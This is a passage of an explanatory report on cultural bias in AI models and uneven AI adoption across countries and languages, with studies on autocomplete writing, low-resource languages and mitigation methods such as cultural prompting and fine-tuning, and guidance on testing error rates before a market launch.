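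The claim in the abstract relies on a different measure:

productivity per suggestion = words written per second / number of suggestions accepted

Indian participants wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted, even among texts with seven or fewer accepted suggestions. But this measure uses a person's whole writing speed with AI instead of the increase that AI produced. If two people each accept two suggestions, and one speeds up from 0.2 to 0.3 words per second and the other from 0.3 to 0.4, both gain 0.1, but the first scores 0.15 and the second 0.2. The Indian participants were slower without AI, so they might have scored lower even if every suggestion had helped them just as much.

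Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They report this difference as highly significant, but their test counts 100 random resamples of the same texts as independent evidence. The spread between those resamples suggests that a four-point difference could easily arise by chance. Indians also accepted more suggestions, which gave them more to change. About 53% of the characters in their texts came from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans.

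### How the Indian essays changed

The experiment gives better evidence that AI affected what people wrote. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the Indian and American texts were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the change is a general effect of many people accepting suggestions from the same model.

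To find out which group's style had changed, the researchers compared AI users in each country with people in the other country who didn't use AI. AI moved Indians toward Americans' usual style more than it moved Americans toward Indians', but both effects were small.

A simple classifier also identified the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of texts written without AI, but only 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails to the boss, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than always guessing "Indian" (about 55%). These emails didn't mention favorite dishes or festivals, so the change must involve phrasing or tone as well. Grammar correction doesn't explain the drop, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

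The essays about Indian subjects lost some details when people wrote with AI. One person writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. An essay written with AI mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any holiday. A description of biryani written without AI named the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices".

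It is less clear that the AI's suggestions changed which subjects people chose. The AI always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival.

| Choice by Indian participants | Without AI (24 people) | With AI (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favorite food | 0 | 3 |
| Christmas as favorite festival | 3 (12.5%) | 5 (13.9%) |
| An Indian public figure | 13 (54%) | 16 (44%) |

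If AI had no effect on food choices, all three people who favored sushi would still be in the larger group about one time in five. The share choosing Christmas barely changed.

The Indian participants were also unusual. They came from Prolific, an English-language website that pays people to take part in studies, and 85% had a degree. People with less exposure to American culture might reject more suggestions or rely on them more. Each participant completed only one session, and the suggestions came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The experiment also didn't test a model with Indian defaults, so it cannot show how much of the change came from GPT-4o's Western lean and how much from autocomplete itself.

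### Adoption where a low-resource language dominates

A chatbot that barely understands someone's language may be no use to them at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether poor language support affects how many people use AI. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it.

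One study used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, classified those languages by how much text they have online, and combined the results with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language (one with little text online) dominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

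Many countries in the low-resource group are also poor, so the researchers used four methods to adjust for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. Ordinary regression fits one equation to all the countries. The weighted methods give more influence to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource group on these measures.

| Method | Estimated effect on AI use | 95% interval |
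|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −1.88 points | −3.77 to 0.01 |
| Weighting | −2.32 points | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting plus a model of AI use | −1.69 points | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Weighted regression for percentages (main estimate) | −2.07 points | −3.76 to −0.38 |

The main estimate is that AI use in these countries would be 12.1% instead of 10.0% without the language disadvantage, or about a fifth higher. Two of the four intervals just include zero. All four estimates are in the same direction, so a language effect is more likely than not, but it could be very small. The estimated effect accounts for less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point gap, most of which is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

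The weighted estimates depend on few countries, because few with a well-resourced language are as poor and poorly connected as those without one. After weighting, the comparison group carries about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries.

Assigning one language to a whole country also causes errors. Angola and Chad count as high-resource because of Portuguese and French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Benin counts as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, even though French is the official language of both. Errors like these usually make the measured difference smaller than the real one. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger effects with other classification rules.

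A different problem could make the estimate too large. Countries that use French or Portuguese also have access to more websites, software and textbooks in those languages, which may make people more likely to go online and try AI. The study didn't measure how well chatbots worked in each country, so it can't separate the effect of chatbot quality from the effect of these other advantages. Misra and colleagues write that better training datasets are "the only solution", but their evidence doesn't test that claim.

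### Why people used English with Copilot

Some people write to a chatbot in English because it works poorly in their own language, and a count of users would miss this. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users in each of 227 countries and territories, and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations.

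In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English, while in Asia, Oceania and Africa it was larger. Languages in which models scored below about 65% on a set of exam questions rarely appeared. Even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages were almost absent.

This result could be explained by people switching to English to get better answers, or by differences in who adopted AI first. The first regular AI users in Nairobi or Dhaka were probably more educated than their neighbors and more likely to know English already. The study compares users with the whole population, so its results can't be used to separate the two explanations.

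Schoolwork may be another reason people used Copilot in English. Judging by the subjects of their conversations, most users in two-thirds of countries turned to Copilot mainly for schoolwork, and this was more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with income). Schools in many African and South Asian countries teach in English, so a Ghanaian student with an English-language assignment might have used English even if Copilot had been excellent in Twi.

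People who spoke no English and got poor answers in their own language probably gave up before their fifth conversation, so the data undercounts them. The Copilot study is therefore good evidence that early users relied heavily on English, but weaker evidence of why they did so.

### When models improve in a language

Daepp and Slaughter suggest that a better test is whether use rises after a new model improves in a particular language. South Korea and Japan are rough examples. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use surged in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with about 18% worldwide.

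Microsoft attributes part of this growth to models' better language skills. On one set of exam questions, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 percentage points to 9. But new models also improved in other ways, and Microsoft mentions national policies in Japan as well. Use also grew by more than 30% in Mongolia, Iran and Laos, so an explanation specific to Japan or Korea can't account for growth across Asia.

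These examples also provide little evidence about the least-served languages, since Misra and colleagues classify Japanese as high-resource and Korean as mid-resource. They found no clear change in the adoption gap for low-resource languages between 2024 and 2025, but a year is a short time to detect one.

### Income, internet access and local content

Microsoft also compares the "Global North" and "Global South", roughly the world's richer and poorer countries. This differs from the division between Western and non-Western countries. Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The second-quarter figures come from a news summary, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

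| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in use between the two groups has widened in percentage points, but use is growing at nearly the same relative rate in both.

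Internet access probably explains much of the difference. Microsoft puts access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Combined with the AI figures for early 2026, that means about 31 AI users per 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. If people online in the South used AI as often as those in the North, about 20% of the South's population would use it, up from the actual 15.4%, and the gap would shrink from 12.1 points to about 7.5. This is only a rough check, because the access figures cover all ages and Microsoft already uses internet access to estimate the number of AI users.

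South Africa shows why it helps to count only people who are online when measuring AI adoption. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* reports that 23.1% of people there use AI and 79.6% use the internet. That is 29 AI users per 100 people online, close to the average for the Global North, where Microsoft estimates that most internet users don't use AI either.

Skills and literacy also affect adoption among people who are online. Microsoft puts the share with basic digital skills at 70.1% in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South. Misra and colleagues note that low literacy can keep people from using AI even where the official language is well supported, but their adjustment didn't include literacy.

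Copilot and other chatbots have free versions, so subscription prices matter less for basic use, but people still have to pay for phones and mobile data. For a company that builds its own service, the cost can depend directly on the language. The customer-service bot, for example, costs five times as much to run in Odia as in English on GPT-4o.

A shortage of local content can discourage people before they reach a chatbot. In a survey reported in Coalition on Digital Impact's *Global Web* (2026), more than half of the organizations working with underserved language communities said that the people they serve can't use the internet effectively in their own language. A chatbot fluent in such a language would help with some tasks, but its users might still face government forms and shop websites that exist only in English or French.

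### Heavy use outside the West

AI products can evidently suit American habits best and still attract a larger share of people in other countries. In early 2026, use was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1% of working-age people, followed by Singapore at 63.4%. The United States ranked 21st at 31.3%, behind South Korea, Qatar and much of Western Europe. If a Western slant kept people away, Western countries should have had the highest use, with the United States near the top.

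The two leaders show that foreign defaults don't prevent very high use, but they are a poor guide to Ethiopia or Nepal because they are rich, well-connected places where many people work in English.

India is harder to interpret because it has many users but an ordinary adoption rate. DESIblitz's *India ranks below nations like El Salvador* gives Microsoft's 2025 estimate as 15.7% of working-age people, close to the world average. India has nearly a billion people of working age, so that is around 150 million users. Pakistan and Bangladesh had lower rates, at 10.3% and 7.1%.

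According to Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026), a Microsoft survey found that 32% of India's AI users have AI agents carry out multi-step work, twice the global average. But many office workers in India use English, and ThePrint's *India's AI ambitions hinge on closing the country's vast language divide* (2026) reports that models still perform poorly in many Indian languages. Rapid adoption among English speakers can therefore continue while other Indians get little benefit.

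Attitudes don't predict use well. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which people outside the West felt more positive about chatbots and trusted AI more than Americans did. Microsoft cites strong enthusiasm for AI in Thailand and Turkey. Yet only 13.4% of working-age Thais used it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), less than half the American rate of 33.0%. Many enthusiasts may be responding to what they hope AI will do, without having used it much.

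People may use a product heavily even when it fits them poorly. In the writing experiment, Indian participants accepted more suggestions than American participants did, although the suggestions were Western by default. A company that tracked only acceptance rates would have concluded that its product suited Indian users better than American users.

### Public services adapted to local users

National averages mostly reflect general products such as ChatGPT. Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight free services that nonprofit organizations run for people in seven countries and 18 languages. They interviewed 17 developers and specialists who had worked on them. Five of the services are:

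| Service | Purpose | Where | Approximate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTS | Health information | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria | 350,000 women |
| FarmerChat | Farming advice | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria | 15,000 farmers |
| ASHABot | Help for health workers | India | 5,000 health workers |
| CataractBot | Help for patients | India | 2,000 patients |
| VetBot | Farming advice | India | Under 500 people |

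The developers had to adapt the services to local languages and to users' literacy, age and customs. The delivery format also matters. PROMPTS, the largest service, handles about 1.1 million text messages a month, while FarmerChat can work with speech, which helps people who read little. Specialists in medicine or farming had to define what counted as a correct answer, and staff had to keep checking the output. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues conclude that this human work mattered more than technical skill alone.

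*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 report by Kapur and Rosenberg for the American think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies in the Global South. It concludes that adoption depends more on how well AI fits into institutions and working routines than on benchmark scores. It also finds that adoption gaps tend to compound for people who already face exclusion, particularly women.

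Institutions can block a capable product, but the quality of the model also limits its use. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that organizations hesitate to build AI into their main work when nobody is clearly responsible for it. A clinic in that position might reject a chatbot that speaks perfect Hausa. If the chatbot misunderstands a pregnant woman's description of her symptoms, even a well-organized clinic has to catch the mistake or do without the tool.

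The eight services also provide only partial evidence of what makes people adopt AI. The researchers chose services that were already running with active users, so they had no failed services to compare them with. They interviewed the people who built and ran the services, not the farmers and patients, and two of the four researchers had helped develop three of the services. The user numbers show that adapted services can reach many people, but not how many would have used an ordinary chatbot.

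### Products that did not fit their users

The adoption studies count users and conversations, but don't record why people left a product or why a company changed it. They therefore don't show whether cultural bias caused a company to lose customers in a country or withdraw a product, which would be the most direct evidence of commercial harm.

The closest example of a product gaining users after it improved for a particular market is in South Korea, though the cause is uncertain. The clearest losses are in face recognition, where Rite Aid was banned from using the technology in its stores and the British government bought a different algorithm for police searches. In both cases, the harm was a false accusation, or the risk of one, against minorities in Western countries. Less serious errors, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong amount to tip in Madrid, are unlikely to lead to a ban or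 a replacement.

A product can fit its users poorly for reasons that have little to do with training data. One Laptop per Child, an older project, supplied cheap computers to schools in poorer countries. Varuvel Dennison and colleagues write that the laptops often sat unused or were used mainly for games, because teachers had no training, lessons didn't include the laptops, and some schools lacked electricity or internet access.

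## Ways to reduce the bias and check the result

An AI developer can try to reduce bias by changing a model's data, its training and the instructions it receives with each question. A company that buys a finished model can usually change only the instructions, and it still has to check whether the product works in a new market.

### Collecting data with consent

People rarely agreed to have their web pages used as training data. Pollard reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) that E.M. Lewis-Jong, chief executive of the Mozilla Data Collective, calls scraping the "original sin" of many AI tools. The collective runs a platform where communities share language and cultural data on terms they set.

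Google worked with universities and other organizations in Africa to build WAXAL, a collection of African speech. Speakers described pictures in their own languages, which should produce more natural speech than reading sentences aloud, as Common Voice volunteers do. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* says that the partners own the recordings they collected, but that anyone can use them under an open license. The license helps a small developer in Kampala, but it may also let large foreign companies build products on the recordings without paying the speakers.

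The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment that 60 organizations signed in September 2026, calls for consent and local ownership but doesn't mention paying contributors. Paying them is fairer and can also affect who takes part. For example, people over sixty made almost none of the Pashto recordings in Common Voice. A project with a budget could pay them to contribute, much as the GeoDE researchers paid for the photos they needed.

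### Labeling the culture in training data

Developers also need to know how much cultural material reaches each stage of training. For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at the AI company Cohere labeled 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. They used a Cohere language model to label each example's subject, the place it was about, the kind of culture involved and, for post-training data, the task. A separate program identified the language.

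The six options for culture were knowledge (such as facts about a festival), dynamics (how people behave toward one another), preference (opinions and values), bias (stereotypes), general (such as a passing mention of a local food) and none. For example, the model labeled a message from someone who hated the Brexit vote as preference, conversation and United Kingdom.

Human annotators checked some of the model's labels in seven language versions. Agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's place labels scored 0.49 to 1.00 against the annotators' majority choice, so they are fairly reliable in most languages. Its culture labels scored only 0.11 to 0.61, and agreement among the annotators themselves was also low (0.24 to 0.57), so these labels are rough.

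Cultural content appeared in 65% of the examples from a multilingual pretraining collection, 12% of those from an instruction dataset, 18% from a preference dataset and less than 1% from a reasoning dataset. Sahu and colleagues describe this as a steady decline, although the share is higher in the preference dataset than in the instruction dataset. Much of the drop comes from the large amount of math in post-training data. The real drop may be smaller, because the researchers labeled whole web pages but only the user's side of post-training examples, and a long page has more chances to mention a country or a dish.

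They then tested two uses of the labels on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. They made 3.1 million training examples by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages. In one test, they further trained a finished version of Tiny Aya on only the 15% of examples with cultural content. In the other, they trained the base model on all the examples, with the labels attached to both prompts and answers as "markers". They left the markers off half the prompts so the model would also learn to work without them.

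| Test | Finished model | Finished model plus cultural examples | Base model trained without markers | Base model trained with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms in different countries (NormAd) | 70.8% | 71.0% | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0% | 67.0% | 41.3% | 47.3% |
| Everyday local facts (BLEnD) | 32.8% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Exam questions (Global MMLU) | 53.5% | 51.9% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
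| Math (MGSM) | 60.1% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 55.1% |

Training only on the cultural examples barely helped and lowered the math score by five points. Markers worked much better on social norms and stereotypes, but not on local facts, which is unsurprising because labels on translated English prompts add no information about daily life in Algeria or Assam. The markers also included the subject and the task, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the cultural labels.

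### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Another approach is to find the groups whose opinions a model reproduces worst and train the model on their survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tests this on three models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 12B (Google), Bielik 11B (the Polish group SpeakLeash), and Qwen3 4B (Alibaba).

They gave each model 63 profiles, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered one World Values Survey question 100 times per profile: how important is God in your life, from 1 to 10? The researchers compared the spread of its answers with that of real people who fit the profile:

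distance = (sum of |F_people(k) − F_model(k)| for k = 1 to 9) / 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. If everyone in a group answers 10 and the model always answers 7, the distance is 3/9, or 0.33. These are the averages by country, with Slovakia standing in for Poland, which was not in that round of the survey:

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
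| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model matched its home country best. Qwen was furthest from China, because it mostly answered 7 or 8, while 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. The other two models' good scores for China are less impressive because the Chinese answers were bunched at one end of the scale, which makes them easier to match than the widely spread American ones.

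Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on the five profiles it matched worst, all American. The 1,180 training examples were answers to questions unrelated to religion, and training took 14 minutes. On the question about God, the distance for those five profiles fell by an average of 16.8%.

However, the distance for Chinese profiles rose by an average of 50%. Afterwards, the five worst-matched profiles were all Chinese people aged 50 or over. The distance for Slovak profiles fell by about 10%, probably because Slovaks are about as religious as Americans. The training seems to have pushed Bielik's answers up the scale for everyone rather than teaching it how Americans answer. The average change across the 58 profiles it hadn't trained on was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the increase for Chinese profiles.

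The same method made Qwen's answers worse for four of the five Chinese profiles it targeted and left the fifth almost unchanged. Qwen's much smaller size may be part of the reason. The study covered one survey question and three countries, so it can't show how often fine-tuning fails in this way, but the result is a good reason to test groups that the training did not target.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

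Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture to answer for. It requires no training, and a company can add the instruction to every conversation. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that when Tao and colleagues tried it on the values map, it moved the later GPT models closer to 71–81% of countries.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models with a 24-question survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. It scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The individualism score, for example, is:

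individualism = 35 × (m₄ − m₁) + 35 × (m₉ − m₆) + constant

Here m₄ is the average answer to question 4, on a scale from 1 to 5. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences on all six dimensions. The multipliers make this measure very sensitive, since a shift of half a point on one question moves the score by 17.5 points. (Other researchers have also criticized Hofstede's dimensions as outdated and too simple.)

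Without a country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming the country brought seven of the eight closer to the six countries overall, but the results varied widely by country:

| Country named | Change in total distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

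When the researchers told the eight models to answer as French people, every model's answers were closer to American answers than to French ones. Llama 3.1's answers moved away from those of the named country in five of six cases. So if cultural prompting works for one country in one model, a developer can't assume it will work for a neighboring country or in another model.

Some answers also exaggerated national differences. Models answering for Japan gave stricter answers than expected about following company rules, and placed less importance on free time than real Japanese respondents do. This is clearer evidence of stereotyping of the Japanese than the advice study provided, because it compares the models' answers with real people's answers to the same questions. Answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 varied most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think they varied too much.

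The risk is lower when the instruction gives the model facts instead of an identity. For example, "The user is in Spain, where the emergency number is 112" provides useful local information without telling the model to imitate a Spanish person. For questions about family or religion, an assistant can ask what matters to the user.

### Debate among several copies of a model

Developers can also give several copies of one model different cultural backgrounds and combine their answers. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used five characters, including an urban planner in Amsterdam, a health worker in Nairobi and a caterer in Amman. Each copy answers the question, reads the other four answers and revises its own to find common ground. A final step merges the revised answers.

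Tan and colleagues tried this on 100 English questions about food, festivals, manners and daily life, using GPT-4o. Eight AI judges, working separately, rated an average of 47.6% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers and 57.6% of its debated ones as free of cultural bias. When a panel of AI judges with different cultural backgrounds voted, the share was 69% for ordinary answers and 86% for debated ones. In a separate comparison, the score rose from 53% with one round of debate to 80% with two, then fell to 64% with three. The researchers didn't repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

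The judges also disagreed widely about the same debated answers. One rated 99% of them as unbiased, and another only 11%.

In *WorldView-Bench* (2026), Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues counted references to eight groups of cultures, including a catch-all "others", in answers to 175 open questions. They scored, from 0 to 100%, how evenly the references were spread across the groups. Eight models averaged 13% with ordinary instructions and 26% when told to consider many worldviews. A team of GPT-4o copies scored 94%, but that follows almost directly from the design, because each copy was told to represent one culture.

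In both studies, answers score higher if they favor no culture, which is often not what a user wants. Someone in Amman who asks what to serve at a wedding needs an answer about Jordanian weddings, and a list of dishes from many cultures is less useful than a "biased" one. Debate is better suited to questions without a local answer, such as a request for ideas for an international school's festival. It also takes more compute, since five copies of the model answering in two rounds, plus a summary, require 11 responses instead of one.

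### Models built for one region

A model built for one language or region might avoid these problems, but the evidence so far is mixed.

Bielik has the best result of the regional models here. Some countries' answers are easier to match than others, so the three models are best compared on the same country. Bielik came closest to the Slovak answers, but it also came closest to the Chinese answers and, very narrowly, to the American ones. It may have been the best of the three at this task overall, with no special advantage in Central Europe.

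Qatar's Fanar model made mostly Western references in tests by Mushtaq and colleagues, with only slightly more Islamic ones than the other models. The questions were all in English, so Fanar might have done better in Arabic. India's Sarvam 105B is much cheaper to run in Odia than GPT-4o, but that comparison didn't cover quality.

The general models in the Bielik and Fanar studies were small or dated from early 2025 or before. A bank in Warsaw or Doha therefore can't use the results to determine whether a regional model would serve its customers better than the best general model of late 2026.

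General models improve quickly and already score almost as well in many languages as in English. A regional developer has to pay for training again to keep up, and Luther and Brown describe the results of early attempts in Sweden and Japan as limited. Regional models make more sense where a language is expensive to process, where data has to stay in the country, or where general models still perform poorly, as in many African languages.

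Training a model on a local language doesn't guarantee that it will reflect local norms. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which English training data about Japanese moral norms worked better for Japan than Japanese-language data with Western norms. Good local data helps both kinds of developer, so funding open datasets is safer than funding only one kind of model.

### Promises and deliveries in 2026

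On September 21, 2026, 60 organizations set a goal of enabling 3.4 billion more people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, along with African and Indian language groups and the governments of Senegal and the United Kingdom, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

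| Project | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commitment | 3.4 billion people within five years | Signatories named; structure and governance still to come |
| Gates Foundation | At least $1 billion over two years for access to AI in general | Plan announced in September |
| LINGUA Africa | Grants for work on more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages | 26 projects chosen in August |
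| Project Vaani | More than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India | Recording under way with Google's funding |
| WAXAL | Open speech data for African languages | Recordings in 27 languages released |

allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the foundation's spending plan, and Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, gives the number of languages. LINGUA Africa received more than 800 applications, as Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports. Each project can get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, and must share resources under an open license, according to ICTworks' *Apply Now $250,000 for African Language AI Projects*. The cash therefore comes to $6.5 million at most. Microsoft also chose projects for under-represented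 European languages early in the year, as Slator's *Microsoft's AI for Good Lab Announces LINGUA Awardees* notes.

WAXAL, an open-access collection of African-language speech, is the clearest example of data that has been delivered. It launched in February with 21 languages and about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech, according to Brittle Paper's *Speech data for 21 African languages is now open access* (2026). Google Research's *WAXAL* reports 27 languages and 1,846 transcribed hours. The Google figures average 68 hours per language, a useful start but much less than the 976 checked hours in the Pashto section of Common Voice.

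The joint commitment includes a promise of honest benchmarks but sets no minimum accuracy for counting someone as able to use a tool. Someone whose chatbot misunderstands one question in three could count toward the 3.4 billion. A secretariat will track what each signatory does. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

### A check before entering a market

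A company about to launch a product can test what it has, even if better data is years away. Suppose a chain of clinics in Kenya wants a voice assistant that books appointments and answers questions about medicines.

The test should start with what patients will actually ask, taken from call records or a small trial. In a survey of 81 people by Sahu and colleagues, the tasks most in need of cultural awareness were creative writing, translation, and emails and messages. That list can suggest ideas, but the clinics' own calls are a better guide. The test should also include cases where a mistake could cause serious harm. For example, the Gates Foundation has warned that a model could translate a Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water".

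The next step is to recruit people like the future patients and have them use the assistant as they would in real life, on cheap phones and in noisy places, switching between Swahili and English. Recruiting older people and people who read little takes deliberate effort because they seldom volunteer.

The clinics should then calculate the error rate for each group, and weight the groups by the patients they expect. These figures are invented:

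| Group | Error rate | Share of current patients | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, English | 6% | 60% | 20% |
| Nairobi, Swahili | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Rural areas, Swahili | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | | **9.2%** | **14.8%** |

Weighting by current patients would understate the expected error rate by more than a third. The clinics should report the group rates as well as the average.

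Local residents should judge whether advice is polite, practical or suitable for a patient who shares a phone with her husband, because an answer key can't settle this. They shouldn't know which model or version produced the answers. Several people should rate each answer, since residents disagree with one another, and the clinics should record the disagreements. AI judges can help sort thousands of answers, but they shouldn't replace patients, since their ratings of the same answers have ranged from 11% to 99% unbiased. Medical staff still have to check whether the advice is correct.

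### How many cases to test

A test on a sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate. If the cases are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured error rate and n is the number of cases. For an error rate of 12%:

| Cases | Margin | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.4 points | 5.6% to 18.4% |
| 400 | ±3.2 points | 8.8% to 15.2% |
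| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | 10.0% to 14.0% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Each group also has its own margin, so 1,000 cases split evenly among ten groups leave each group with a margin of about six points. If one group has a 12% error rate and another 18%, 100 cases from each are too few to show that the difference is real, because the margin on the six-point gap is nearly ten points. With 1,000 cases from each, it is about three points.

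These figures assume that the cases are independent. Fifty recordings from each of 20 people give a much less precise estimate than one recording from each of 1,000 people, because a person the assistant misunderstands once is likely to be misunderstood again. If a tenth of the variation in errors comes from differences between speakers, the 1,000 recordings from 20 people carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2 points to nearly 5. Recruiting more people is then more useful than collecting more recordings from the same people.

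Detecting rare but dangerous errors requires larger samples. If none of 300 answers gives harmful medical advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

The clinics should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or the clinics change its instructions. GPT-5.2 gave worse answers than GPT-4.1 in some languages, so a newer model isn't always better for a particular market. Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the error rate rises from 12% to 14% on 1,000 independent cases. That rise alone could be chance. But if 40 answers went from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the update had made no difference. Before switching, the clinics should find out which patients the 40 new errors affect.
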